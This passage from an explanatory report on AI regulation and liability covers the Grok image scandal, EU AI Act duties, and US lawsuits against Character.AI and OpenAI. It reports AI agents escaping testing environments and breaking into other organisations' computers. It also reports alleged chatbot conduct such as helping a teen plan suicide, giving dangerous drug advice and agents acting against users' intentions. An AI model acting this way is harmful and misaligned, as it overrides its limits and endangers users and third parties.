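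Staffing may have mattered too. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. She compares this with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year.

The release decision also made the abuse easier. Other tools could already make such pictures, but users had to find the tools and then an audience. On X, the photographs, the tool and the audience were in one place, and Grok published each result automatically. Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH, told the Times that no earlier tool had combined such distribution and ease of use. A review of the image model alone might have found that it would undress people in photographs, but the public replies were a feature of X, so reviewers would have had to test the model and X together.

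### Which company answers

When the pictures spread in January, xAI both made Grok and owned X. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, then took over xAI, which has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence. By April, SpaceX was listing the allegations as a risk to its business and warning that it could lose access to some markets, according to The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). In May, it disclosed that it had set aside more than $500 million for possible losses in lawsuits, partly because of complaints about Grok's images (Zeff and Dave, *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*, 2026).

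Regulators still face several companies after the mergers. Ofcom's case is against X Internet Unlimited Company, which provides X in Britain, and common ownership did not extend Ofcom's powers to the Grok app. Oregon sued four companies together: SpaceX, X Corp. and two with Super Intelligence in their names. That makes it harder for the model's developer and the network's operator to avoid liability by blaming each other.

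SpaceX is also a much richer defendant than xAI. But owning a subsidiary does not normally make a parent company liable for what the subsidiary did, and SpaceX did not yet own xAI when Grok was posting millions of these pictures. The states will probably have to show that SpaceX took on xAI's liabilities or did something wrong itself after the takeover.

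## The EU AI Act: separate duties for models and for uses

Some of the AI Act's main duties apply to the developer of a general-purpose model because of what the model can do, regardless of how people use it. Whoever supplies a system for a listed high-risk use, such as hiring, has separate duties that don't depend on which model the system runs on. Both sets of duties can apply when an assistant ranks job applicants, and the developer's terms of use may determine which company is accountable for the ranking.

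The European Commission's original 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their use. The Council and the European Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). In 2023, while negotiations continued, Claire Boine and David Rolnick compared the effort to fit general-purpose AI into the Act to fitting a square peg into a round hole, because the original design assumed that each system has an intended purpose.

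### Duties on the model

Article 53 applies to every general-purpose model on the EU market. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended Act, sets out the developer's four main duties:

- keep records of how it trained and tested the model, and give them to regulators on request;
- give companies that build the model into their own systems enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
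- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content.

Developers of free, open-source models are mostly exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk". This means a risk that is specific to the most advanced abilities, significantly affects the EU market or society, and can spread widely through products built on the model.

The Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb multiplies the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) by the number of pieces of text in its training data, then by six. By this estimate, training on 15 trillion pieces of text takes about 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for a model with 400 billion parameters, which is above the threshold, and about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> for one with 70 billion, which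 is below it. The developer of the larger model must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent.

Under Article 55, the developer of a model with systemic risk must also test it, including by attacking its safeguards, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. The developer must report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against intruders.

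A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), every developer following the Code must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation overlaps with persuasion, which OpenAI's framework no longer covers. These developers must also test models with the tools and software that turn them into agents, and must restrict or withhold a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

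Developers also have to look for other systemic risks, but unfair ranking of job applicants would probably not count as one, because it isn't specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. Far simpler software can also rank people unfairly.

A developer can use the Code as evidence of compliance, but following it doesn't shift the burden of proof to the regulator. Gardhouse and colleagues write that following the Code gives a developer a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators assume it complies unless they can show otherwise. But the Act's text reserves that presumption for European harmonised standards, as the European Parliament points out, and by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

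### Duties on the use

Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it is a product that already needs outside approval, or a safety component of one. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose falls under Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. In employment, the list covers software intended to filter job applications or evaluate candidates.

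The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only do a narrow procedural task or prepare material for somebody else's assessment. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning it uses automated processing to evaluate personal characteristics such as performance at work. Ranking applicants almost certainly involves profiling, so a developer couldn't avoid the high-risk rules by pointing out that a recruiter makes the final choice.

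| | General-purpose model | High-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | What the model can do | What somebody intends the system for |
| Who has most of the duties | The model's developer | The system's provider |
| Main work | Documentation and, for the most capable models, tests for systemic risk | Tests and safeguards for the particular use |
| Example of a harm it targets | Help with a cyberattack | Unfair rejection of job applicants |

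The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks for as long as people use it, examine the data for bias, and test the system against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand. These rules suit the CV screener, with its 1,000 held-back applications, but they suit a general agent less well because, as Gardhouse and colleagues argue, accuracy can only be judged against a standard for a correct answer. Their example is an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities.

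The employer, as deployer, has lighter duties. It must put a competent person in charge of oversight, keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system on them. A person who uses an assistant for non-professional purposes has none of these duties.

### When a general assistant counts as high-risk

The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documents. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside that purpose. If the developer of a general assistant never mentions hiring in its instructions or other materials, it might therefore expect hiring to fall outside the assistant's intended purpose.

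The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on May 19, take the opposite view. The key paragraph, number 12, involves several steps:

1. The regulator looks at everything the provider has written about the system, including contracts, terms of service, usage policies and advertising.
2. If these materials present the system as broadly applicable and "do not consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses", its intended purpose includes those uses.
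3. This holds in particular for uses that are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do.
4. A ban in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing in effect promote the banned use.
5. Any limits must be clear, concrete and coherent across all the materials.

Silence therefore counts against the developer. This makes practical sense, because a company that sells an assistant for any task has invited people to use it for hiring. But the legal basis is open to challenge. The ban on undressing tools covers systems for which the forbidden pictures are either the intended purpose or a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". Article 6 has no wording about foreseeable results, so a developer could argue that lawmakers meant it to cover only intended uses. The Commission could reply that "any task" is itself a statement of intent. Its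 guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the Act's meaning.

It is also unclear when a provider's ban on high-risk uses is enough. Gardhouse and colleagues read the Act to mean that a disclaimer alone is insufficient if the provider's materials indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. The draft is somewhat more lenient, since a ban alone is insufficient where the provider's presentation provides for or promotes the use. The difference matters for a capable assistant, which can obviously rank CVs even if its provider never encourages that use.

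The draft also focuses on what the developer writes. Paragraph 12 doesn't require a filter that blocks lists of applicants, or address a developer whose own usage data show recruiters ignoring the ban. By contrast, the US test for medical devices lets regulators consider what a company knows about actual use. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) advises developers of agents to ask what deployers will use the agent for and which uses are reasonably foreseeable. This is prudent for a developer that doesn't want its classification to depend on a favourable reading of the draft.

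The Act gave the Commission until February 2, 2026, to issue guidelines. The consultation on the draft ran until July 23, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). It does not appear to have published one by early December. The draft still matters because national authorities will probably start from the Commission's reading. Secure Privacy (2026), which sells compliance software, advises companies that classify a system differently from the draft to keep a file explaining why.

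### One assistant in four versions

Suppose an employer's recruiter asks a general AI assistant to rank 1,000 applications for office jobs. The table assumes that the high-risk rules already apply and that the final guidelines match the draft.

| Version | Is the assistant high-risk? | Who has the provider's duties for hiring? |
|---|---|---|
| The terms don't mention hiring | Probably | The developer |
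| The terms forbid hiring uses | No, if all other materials are consistent | Nobody, or possibly the employer |
| The developer markets it for hiring | Yes | The developer |
| The employer adapts it for hiring | Yes | Usually the employer |

#### The terms don't mention hiring

The developer describes the product as an assistant for all kinds of office work. Ranking CVs is feasible and foreseeable, and nothing excludes it, so under the draft the assistant is high-risk and the developer is its provider.

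The same reasoning applies to marking exams, scoring loan applications and every other Annex III use that the assistant could perform. The developer would have to choose measures, thresholds and test data for each use, which would require a list of uses that no reviewer of a general assistant has managed to write. Few developers would accept that burden when they could exclude these uses in their documents instead. The draft would therefore most likely lead to many carefully written exclusions and fewer tests of hiring than a first reading suggests.

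#### The terms forbid hiring uses

The developer now forbids customers to use the assistant to evaluate job applicants. If its website offers a sample prompt for comparing five CVs, the ban fails because the example promotes the prohibited use. A ban only on hiring decisions made without human review would also be too narrow, because customers could still use the assistant to rank applicants for a recruiter.

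If the exclusion is consistent, the assistant is not high-risk and its developer has no duties for hiring. The recruiter may paste in the applications anyway, but her employer becomes the provider only if it has modified the assistant's intended purpose. The Act doesn't make clear whether using a product against its terms is enough to modify its purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on this part of the Act.

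If use alone is not enough, nobody is the provider of a high-risk system. The employer doesn't have a deployer's duties either, because those also depend on the system being high-risk. Applicants then have to rely on other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection. The Act's concept of foreseeable misuse doesn't help them, because it matters mainly in the risk management of systems that are already high-risk.

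#### The developer markets it for hiring

In this version of the case, the developer's sales team shows employers a slide titled "Shortlist candidates in minutes". The Act's definition of intended purpose includes sales materials, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the draft guidelines, and a ban on this use in the fine print of the terms won't protect the developer.

The developer has to test the assistant for hiring before it goes on sale, and would need something like the CV screener's table of selection rates to do so. The employer, as a deployer, must follow the instructions and oversee the results. A city council acting as the employer would also have to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, but most private employers would not.

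#### The employer adapts it

The employer writes its own scoring rules, connects the assistant to its recruitment database and gives the result to all its recruiters as "Applicant Ranker". Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. It also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. The employer has to meet the provider's duties even if only its own staff use the tool.

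Responsibility is harder to assign if the developer's terms didn't mention hiring. Under the draft, the assistant was already high-risk before the employer adapted it, so the employer becomes the provider only through the assistant's new name or a substantial modification. The developer might argue that it had never classified the assistant as high-risk and that the employer gave it a new purpose. Either way, the developer would stop being the provider only for the employer's version and would keep its duties towards everyone else.

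The employer can test Applicant Ranker on past applications, but it didn't train the model and may not know how the model fails. The 2026 amendment specifies that the original provider must help by supplying sufficient technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failures, and giving targeted access for testing. The provider doesn't have this duty if it "clearly specified" that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

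A consistent ban on hiring uses therefore protects the developer by keeping the assistant out of the high-risk category and by removing the duty to help an employer that makes it high-risk anyway. An employer that builds on the model through the API still gets the information that Article 53 requires. An employer that adapts the finished assistant may get nothing, and could be responsible for a system it can only partly examine.

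### Responsibility inside the developer

Article 55 requires a company to manage systemic risk but does not specify which of its managers must do so. Commitment 8 of the Code of Practice addresses this. The European Commission's October 2026 report on interpreting the commitment, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, lists four responsibilities that a developer must define and assign.

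| Responsibility | What it involves | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company manages systemic risk | A committee of the board |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | The executives who run research and products |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the risk owners and checking their work | A chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Giving the board independent evidence that the process works | Internal auditors, with outside auditors where appropriate |

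Suppose a new model is much better at hacking than the last one. The head of research is responsible for the risk and proposes to release the model with a new filter. The risk officer checks whether the testers had enough time and whether the filter works as well as the head of research believes. Auditors check whether staff followed the company's procedure, and the board's committee asks what happens if they did not.

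The arrangement works only if different people hold these responsibilities. The Code recommends that the executive in charge of support and monitoring not also run research or product development. OpenAI's safety teams report to Mia Glaese, whose job also covers research. The company would therefore follow this recommendation only if another senior executive, with no stake in research or products, did the monitoring.

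The Code also requires developers to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. OpenAI is short of computing power, so it could struggle to provide enough for a monitoring team to repeat doubtful tests.

The safety framework that developers write under the Code has to describe who holds which responsibility. That would help an investigator find out who accepted a risk before a release. But these roles cover only systemic risk, so none of the four people would have to examine how the assistant ranks job applicants.

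### Should the law regulate models or uses?

Wang and colleagues doubt that general tests of a model show much about how well it does a specific job, and they want regulators to focus on uses.

Hiring illustrates their point. A test of reasoning would not have revealed the gap between the CV screener's selection rates, but the employer knows the job, has past applications and can see who gets hired. A rule about hiring also applies equally to an assistant and a simple scoring program, whereas a computing-power threshold would miss the scoring program.

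Supporters of duties on models argue that regulators can examine the handful of developers who supply models far more easily than the huge number of companies that deploy them. Developers can also act before release, and they control the source of many faults, as OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering version of GPT-4o showed. Gardhouse and colleagues add that it is more reliable for the developer to prevent a model from reproducing sensitive training data than for every company downstream to build its own overlapping safeguard.

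Small deployers may also be unable to detect a fault. Suppose an assistant recommends 30% of one group of applicants and 24% of another, although both are equally qualified. An employer with 50 applicants from each group might see 15 and 12 recommendations, a difference that could easily be luck. A developer that tested 5,000 applications from each group would see about 1,500 and 1,200, a difference too large to be luck. Evidence of harm in one use may therefore be visible only to somebody who can combine data from many uses.

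Gardhouse and colleagues also acknowledge that a developer can't fully anticipate risks that appear only when another company connects the model to particular tools in a particular workplace. This is a weakness of duties on models, and it means deployers have to continue the developer's risk management. Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that rules centred on separate models or systems can deal with agents, whose risks come partly from the setting and the number of companies involved.

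The two sides therefore agree on a good deal. Wang and colleagues accept rules for models where the harm could be catastrophic, and Gardhouse and colleagues accept that deployers have responsibilities. The harder cases are common, serious harms that are not catastrophic, such as biased rankings or bad medical advice. These harms often start in the model but become visible only in use.

For those cases, the Act's exception to the duty to help is hard to defend on either view, because it lets the company that controls the model withhold information from the company that knows how it is being used. A developer could fairly object to helping with a use it has forbidden, especially if that means exposing trade secrets, but the Act already protects trade secrets separately. A minimum duty to disclose known failures would place little burden on the developer and would matter a great deal to an employer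 about to reject 700 people.

### What applies in December 2026

Regulation 2026/1744, the amendment that postponed the high-risk rules, took effect on July 27, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules were delayed partly because the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow. The first of these standards, on quality management, appeared only in October.

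| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| December 2, 2026 | The ban on undressing tools and on tools for making child abuse material |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties on high-risk uses in Annex III, including hiring |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties on high-risk AI in regulated products |

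For another year, therefore, an employer in any of the four versions can use an assistant to rank applicants without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements. Other laws still apply, including the EU's Product Liability Directive on compensation for defective products. Meanwhile, the Commission is collecting comments until January 15 on a template for the assessment of fundamental rights, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

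Systems already on the market when the rules start will mostly be exempt until their design changes significantly. An old CV screener could stay exempt for years. A general assistant would probably lose the exemption much sooner because its developer keeps changing it, though the Act leaves room for argument about which updates are significant.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the same amendment gave the Commission's AI Office a larger part in enforcement. The office's first serious case concerns models. In the summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their testing environments and broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on September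 11 that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". A recall would affect every use of a model, as the US order against Fable 5 did in June.

So far the Commission has only asked for information. It sent both companies requests in October, and Uuk reports that it later asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales. Uuk also summarises an open letter to EU leaders, whose signatories complain that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations and ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

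The Commission may not have the power to act on these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises this doubt. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. The Commission's best answer may be Article 55, which requires developers to assess systemic risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate, temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an agent that escaped. If the exemption covers the incidents, the Commission would have to show that the companies failed in their duties for models they had already released, even though the damage happened in the laboratory.

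## Lawsuits over ChatGPT and Character.AI: who is liable

Regulators can fine a developer under the EU AI Act, but people harmed by its model have to sue to be compensated. In the United States, they have relied mostly on state laws about defective products, negligence and deceptive trade practices that long predate chatbots. No court appears to have decided yet, after hearing evidence, whether a chatbot's developer is liable for a death or injury. The most informative ruling came early in a case against Character Technologies and Google, before the companies settled.

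| Case | Filed | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies and Google | October 2024 | Nearly all claims survived a first challenge in May 2025; settlement agreed in January 2026 |
| Raine v. OpenAI | August 2025 | Allegations, which OpenAI disputes |
| Later private suits against OpenAI in California | Most recently October 2026 | Allegations; one court proceeding coordinates many of them |
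| Florida v. OpenAI | June 2026 | Allegations |
| Eight other states v. OpenAI | October 2026 | Allegations |

### What the claims require

The Florida Attorney General's complaint against OpenAI (2026) includes all the main kinds of claim. Details vary between states, but the claims generally work as follows.

| Claim | What the claimant must show | What the company must have been able to foresee | What must have caused the harm |
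|---|---|---|---|
| Defective design | The product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect, or its risks outweighed its benefits | The way the person used it | The defect |
| Failure to warn | The maker gave no adequate warning of a danger | The danger | The lack of a warning |
| Negligence | The company had a duty of care and was careless | A general risk of harm to others | The carelessness |
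| Deceptive practices | The company misled reasonable consumers | No particular injury, though penalties can depend on what it should have known | In private suits, the deception |

Florida's complaint describes the 2025 death of Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager whose parents have sued OpenAI. ChatGPT allegedly told him he could safely combine kratom, a supplement, with Xanax, an anti-anxiety drug. A family in this position could bring a design claim, arguing that an assistant should never give personalised advice on recreational drugs, and would not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI was careless. To win a warning claim, they would have to show that a clear warning would have stopped him.

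To prove negligence, the plaintiffs would have to show that OpenAI could foresee young people asking about drugs, which is not difficult, and that it took too little care. To prove deception, they might cite advertisements that present ChatGPT as helpful for managing health, but they would need evidence that these misled the user. Causation is likely to be the hardest part of all four claims to prove, because a person decided what to do with ChatGPT's answer.

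A state that sues for penalties has an easier task because it can ask a court to punish a misleading statement without showing that the statement caused a particular death.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app's chatbots play characters, and he mostly talked to ones from *Game of Thrones*. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he fell in love with one of them, withdrew from ordinary life and killed himself in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with it. His therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media.

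On May 21, 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. At that stage, the court had to accept the facts alleged in her complaint as true and ask only whether they could support her claims, so it did not decide whether the app caused Sewell's death.

#### Is a chatbot a product?

Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, so the strict rules on defective products did not apply. American courts have also generally refused to treat words and ideas as products. One rejected a product claim over a video game that had allegedly inspired a stabbing. But a Florida court had accepted a product claim over Lyft's app. The plaintiff, who was hit by a Lyft driver, said the app's design had distracted the driver.

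The court in Garcia's case made the same distinction. It treated Character.AI as a product so far as her claims arose from defects in the app, but not so far as they arose from the ideas or expressions in it. Garcia alleged that the app was defective because it did not check ages, gave users no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms such as stuttering. She also complained about the content of the chats, including sexual conversations and remarks about suicide.

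This line is hard to apply to a chatbot, because the design produces the words. The court reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. A broad reading of that reasoning would make almost any harmful answer a design defect, since the developer could have trained the model to answer differently. A narrower reading would cover only features such as age checks. Sam Nelson's parents would then have to blame a feature, such as ChatGPT's memory or its readiness to agree with users, and not just the wrong answer about kratom.

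The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes, because users have a right to receive it. The court let them assert their users' rights but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output is speech. If a higher court decides that the output is speech, developers will have a strong defence against many of these claims.

#### Duty, warnings and deception

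Under Florida law, people are not normally responsible for preventing another person's suicide unless they have custody of that person, as a hospital does of a confined patient. Garcia conceded that the companies did not have custody of her son. The court still found that she had sufficiently alleged a duty of care, because the companies had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and were in a position to control it. Any developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers has similar control, so this part of the ruling could apply to much more than apps that play characters.

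On the warning claim, the defendants objected that Garcia had not shown any habit of restricting her son's use of technology or reading warnings. The court did not require this at that stage and found it enough that she said she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the dangers. She would have had to prove this at a trial.

The court also accepted her deception claim, because she alleged that the characters insisted they were real people and that Sewell believed them. It noted that she never specifically alleged that he believed the app's "therapists" were licensed, although he had talked to one. The court rejected only her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

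### Google and the component parts doctrine

Garcia argued that Google, which did not run Character.AI, was liable as the maker of a component of the app. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character Technologies after working at Google on LaMDA, an earlier language model. Google later supplied the company with computing power, and in August 2024 it rehired both men as part of a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model.

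Under the component parts doctrine, a supplier is liable for harm from a finished product in either of these situations:

- The component itself was defective and caused the harm.
- The supplier took a substantial part in building the component into the product, this made the product defective, and the defect caused the harm.

Suppose a factory sells brake pads to a bicycle maker. If the pads crumble and a rider crashes, the factory is liable. If the pads are sound but the bicycle maker fits them badly, the factory is liable only if its engineers helped design the fitting.

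Garcia alleged that Google had invented and first built the model underlying Character.AI, had contributed technology to the app, and had supplied chips the product could not have existed without. The District Court ruled that these allegations could support holding Google liable both as a component maker and for knowingly helping Character Technologies to distribute a defective product. Google would not have been liable merely because the app used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. The court contrasted the allegations with an older case, in which a company had designed car seats together with the car maker Saturn, but that design work did not by itself amount to a substantial part in fitting the seats into the cars. A Google spokesperson told Law360 that the company had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it".

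#### Why an adapted model fits the doctrine badly

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so an investigator cannot take the original model out of a fine-tuned one and test it, as they could with the brake pads of a wrecked bicycle. Wang and colleagues add that a company can fine-tune a model without knowing how the developer built it, and the developer need not know what the fine-tuning is for. Each company may therefore be unable to explain its own share of a fault.

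Comparing the two versions can recover some of the evidence. Suppose a clinic fine-tunes a model to answer patients, and the model tells one patient to take a dangerous dose. A model's answers can vary, so an expert asks each version the patient's question 1,000 times. The table shows two possible results, with invented figures.

| | Original model | Fine-tuned model | Share of the dangerous answers due to fine-tuning |
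|---|---|---|---|
| Result A | 20 dangerous answers | 100 dangerous answers | 80% |
| Result B | 70 dangerous answers | 100 dangerous answers | 30% |

The last column is the increase divided by the fine-tuned model's total, which assumes that fine-tuning removed no dangerous answers. Civil courts usually ask whether something was more likely than not to have caused the harm. Result A would therefore point to the clinic and result B to the developer. But the test requires both versions of the model, and developers retire old ones. The clinic may also have changed its standing instructions since the patient asked.

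Even with both versions, the court would need a standard for judging the original model. It can judge brake pads by whether they stop a bicycle. But if the developer never offered the model for advice on doses, it is much less clear that sometimes getting doses wrong made it defective when the clinic received it.

The substantial-part test is also ambiguous when the clinic uses a model through an API. The developer still runs the model and can update it, filter its answers or suspend the clinic's account, which looks like taking a substantial part in the finished product. But the developer may offer the same service to thousands of customers and know nothing about this clinic, which makes it less involved than the company that designed Saturn's seats. Garcia alleged an unusually close relationship between Google and one customer, so the ruling gives little guidance on ordinary API customers.

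#### The settlement

Garcia had agreed to settle with Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, according to a January 7, 2026, court filing that Duffy reports on in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Families in Colorado, New York and Texas agreed to settle similar cases. The court documents did not disclose the terms, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause.

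The settlement does not establish that the app was defective or that Google supplied part of it. The May 2025 ruling does not bind other courts, though lawyers can cite its reasoning. AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* takes the ruling as a sign that existing law is flexible enough to handle harm from AI. That is fair when it comes to bringing a claim, but because the case ended before trial, it left open whether a family can prove which design choice led to a death.

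### Raine v. OpenAI and the later private suits

Adam Raine was 16 when he killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. His family sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025. In its own complaint, Florida repeats the family's allegations that ChatGPT helped Adam plan his death, wrote a note for him, and discouraged him from leaving a sign that might have led someone to stop him. It allegedly never refused to continue, although his distress was clear.

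OpenAI's defences include misuse and its terms of use. Misuse is a strong defence if the maker could not have expected it. Under the design test that Florida uses, a maker is also responsible for uses it could reasonably have foreseen. A maker can easily foresee that some teenagers will confide in an assistant that talks like a friend. But OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of planning suicide came after Adam's death, so his family will need evidence of what the company knew, or should have known, beforehand.

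The terms of use can show what OpenAI forbade and what a user accepted. They are weak evidence that the product was safe, because a rule for users doesn't prevent the model from answering. A rule against using an assistant to plan self-harm also does little to protect people in despair, who are the most likely to break it.

OpenAI may have a better argument on causation. People who kill themselves often have several serious problems, and the company can argue that Adam would have died without ChatGPT. His family can point to particular moments in the conversations. If ChatGPT did talk him out of leaving a sign, a different answer at that moment might have saved him. That claim is more specific than saying the assistant worsened his mood over several months, and a court could test it against the chat records.

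Other families and users have also sued. MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety* lists seven suits, with claims that include product liability, negligence, wrongful death, assisted suicide and involuntary manslaughter. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that helped bring those suits, filed four more with other lawyers on October 14, 2026, as Bernard and Hendrix report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The day before, a mother filed a proposed class action in federal court over OpenAI's collection of children's data.

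California's courts have grouped many of the private cases as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, and Tech Justice Law expects the four new ones to join it. One judge can then handle shared questions, such as whether ChatGPT is a product. Causation must still be settled separately for each user, because the users had different histories and may have talked to different versions of the model.

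Some claimants never used ChatGPT. In May 2026 the widow of one of two people killed in a shooting at Florida State University sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had advised the gunman. She had no chance to read a warning or stop using the product, so the defences based on a user's own conduct don't apply to her. But OpenAI can argue that the gunman's crime, not its product, caused the deaths.

### Nine states, one product and many harms

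On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It also sued the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally, alleging that he pushed out GPT-4o without enough safety review. The complaint's ten counts cover unfair and deceptive practices, two levels of negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance. Florida asks for damages, penalties and orders that would change how OpenAI markets ChatGPT and collects data from children under 13.

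The alleged harms have little in common apart from the product:

- help and encouragement for suicide and mass shootings;
- dangerous medical and drug advice;
- wrong tax advice and invented court cases, which some lawyers then cited;
- addiction, loneliness and weaker critical thinking, especially among teenagers;
- collection of children's personal data without parents' consent.

Florida cites ChatGPT's wide range of advertised uses in its case against OpenAI. The advertisements it describes show ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm, price a family's tamales, mend cars and write self-care plans. Florida argues that they mislead because they don't mention that ChatGPT makes mistakes. A company that sells a CV screener makes claims about hiring, which a court can check. If a company says its product is safe and reliable for nearly anything, a serious failure in any use is evidence that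 the claim is false.

The breadth also causes difficulties for Florida. Age checks might protect a child but would not stop a lawyer from citing an invented case. Florida describes its safer alternative design mainly as a chatbot with more safety testing and without "the harm-causing features described in this Complaint". A court would need something much more precise to order a change.

The evidence in Florida's complaint is also uneven. In one of the stronger studies, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as teenagers and typically got a brief warning from ChatGPT followed by detailed plans for drug use, extreme diets or self-injury. Several other studies cover AI chatbots in general or companion apps, so they are weaker evidence about ChatGPT. Florida also cites the Oxford-led trial of medical advice as proof that chatbots misdiagnose people as often as people misdiagnose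 themselves, but most of the failures in that trial arose from the interaction between the model and the user. That could still be a design defect, though a different one from a lack of medical knowledge.

#### The October suits

On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately in their own courts. The states share lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints. According to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*, the central charge is that OpenAI broke laws on unfair and deceptive trade by marketing its products as safe while speeding up its safety testing. The states cite, among other things, the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app and an allegedly broken pledge of computing power for safety research.

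Most of the harms these states allege match those Florida alleges, but these states also object to agents that act against their users' intentions. Iowa has a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents, and Montana makes claims under its privacy law. In the same document, the states therefore complain about a child's conversations and a break-in at another company's computers, both involving one product.

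OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would keep adding safeguards, though no system could be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The company introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter protections and parental controls, in August. A judge may decide that these measures make an order unnecessary now, but OpenAI would still face the claim that it called ChatGPT safe before it had them.

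The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Florida's law allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, so the size of a penalty could depend on how a court counts violations. If a million Floridians saw a misleading advertising campaign, the maximum would be $10,000 if the court treated the campaign as a single violation and $10 billion if it counted each person who saw it.

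Court-ordered safeguards could affect people far beyond the states that sued. Nine courts might each order different safeguards, and OpenAI would then have to build versions for particular states or apply the strictest rules to everybody. More demands may follow, since British Columbia sued in September and ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users* describes a broad investigation led by New York and California, which have not joined these suits.

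### The comparison with telephones and computers

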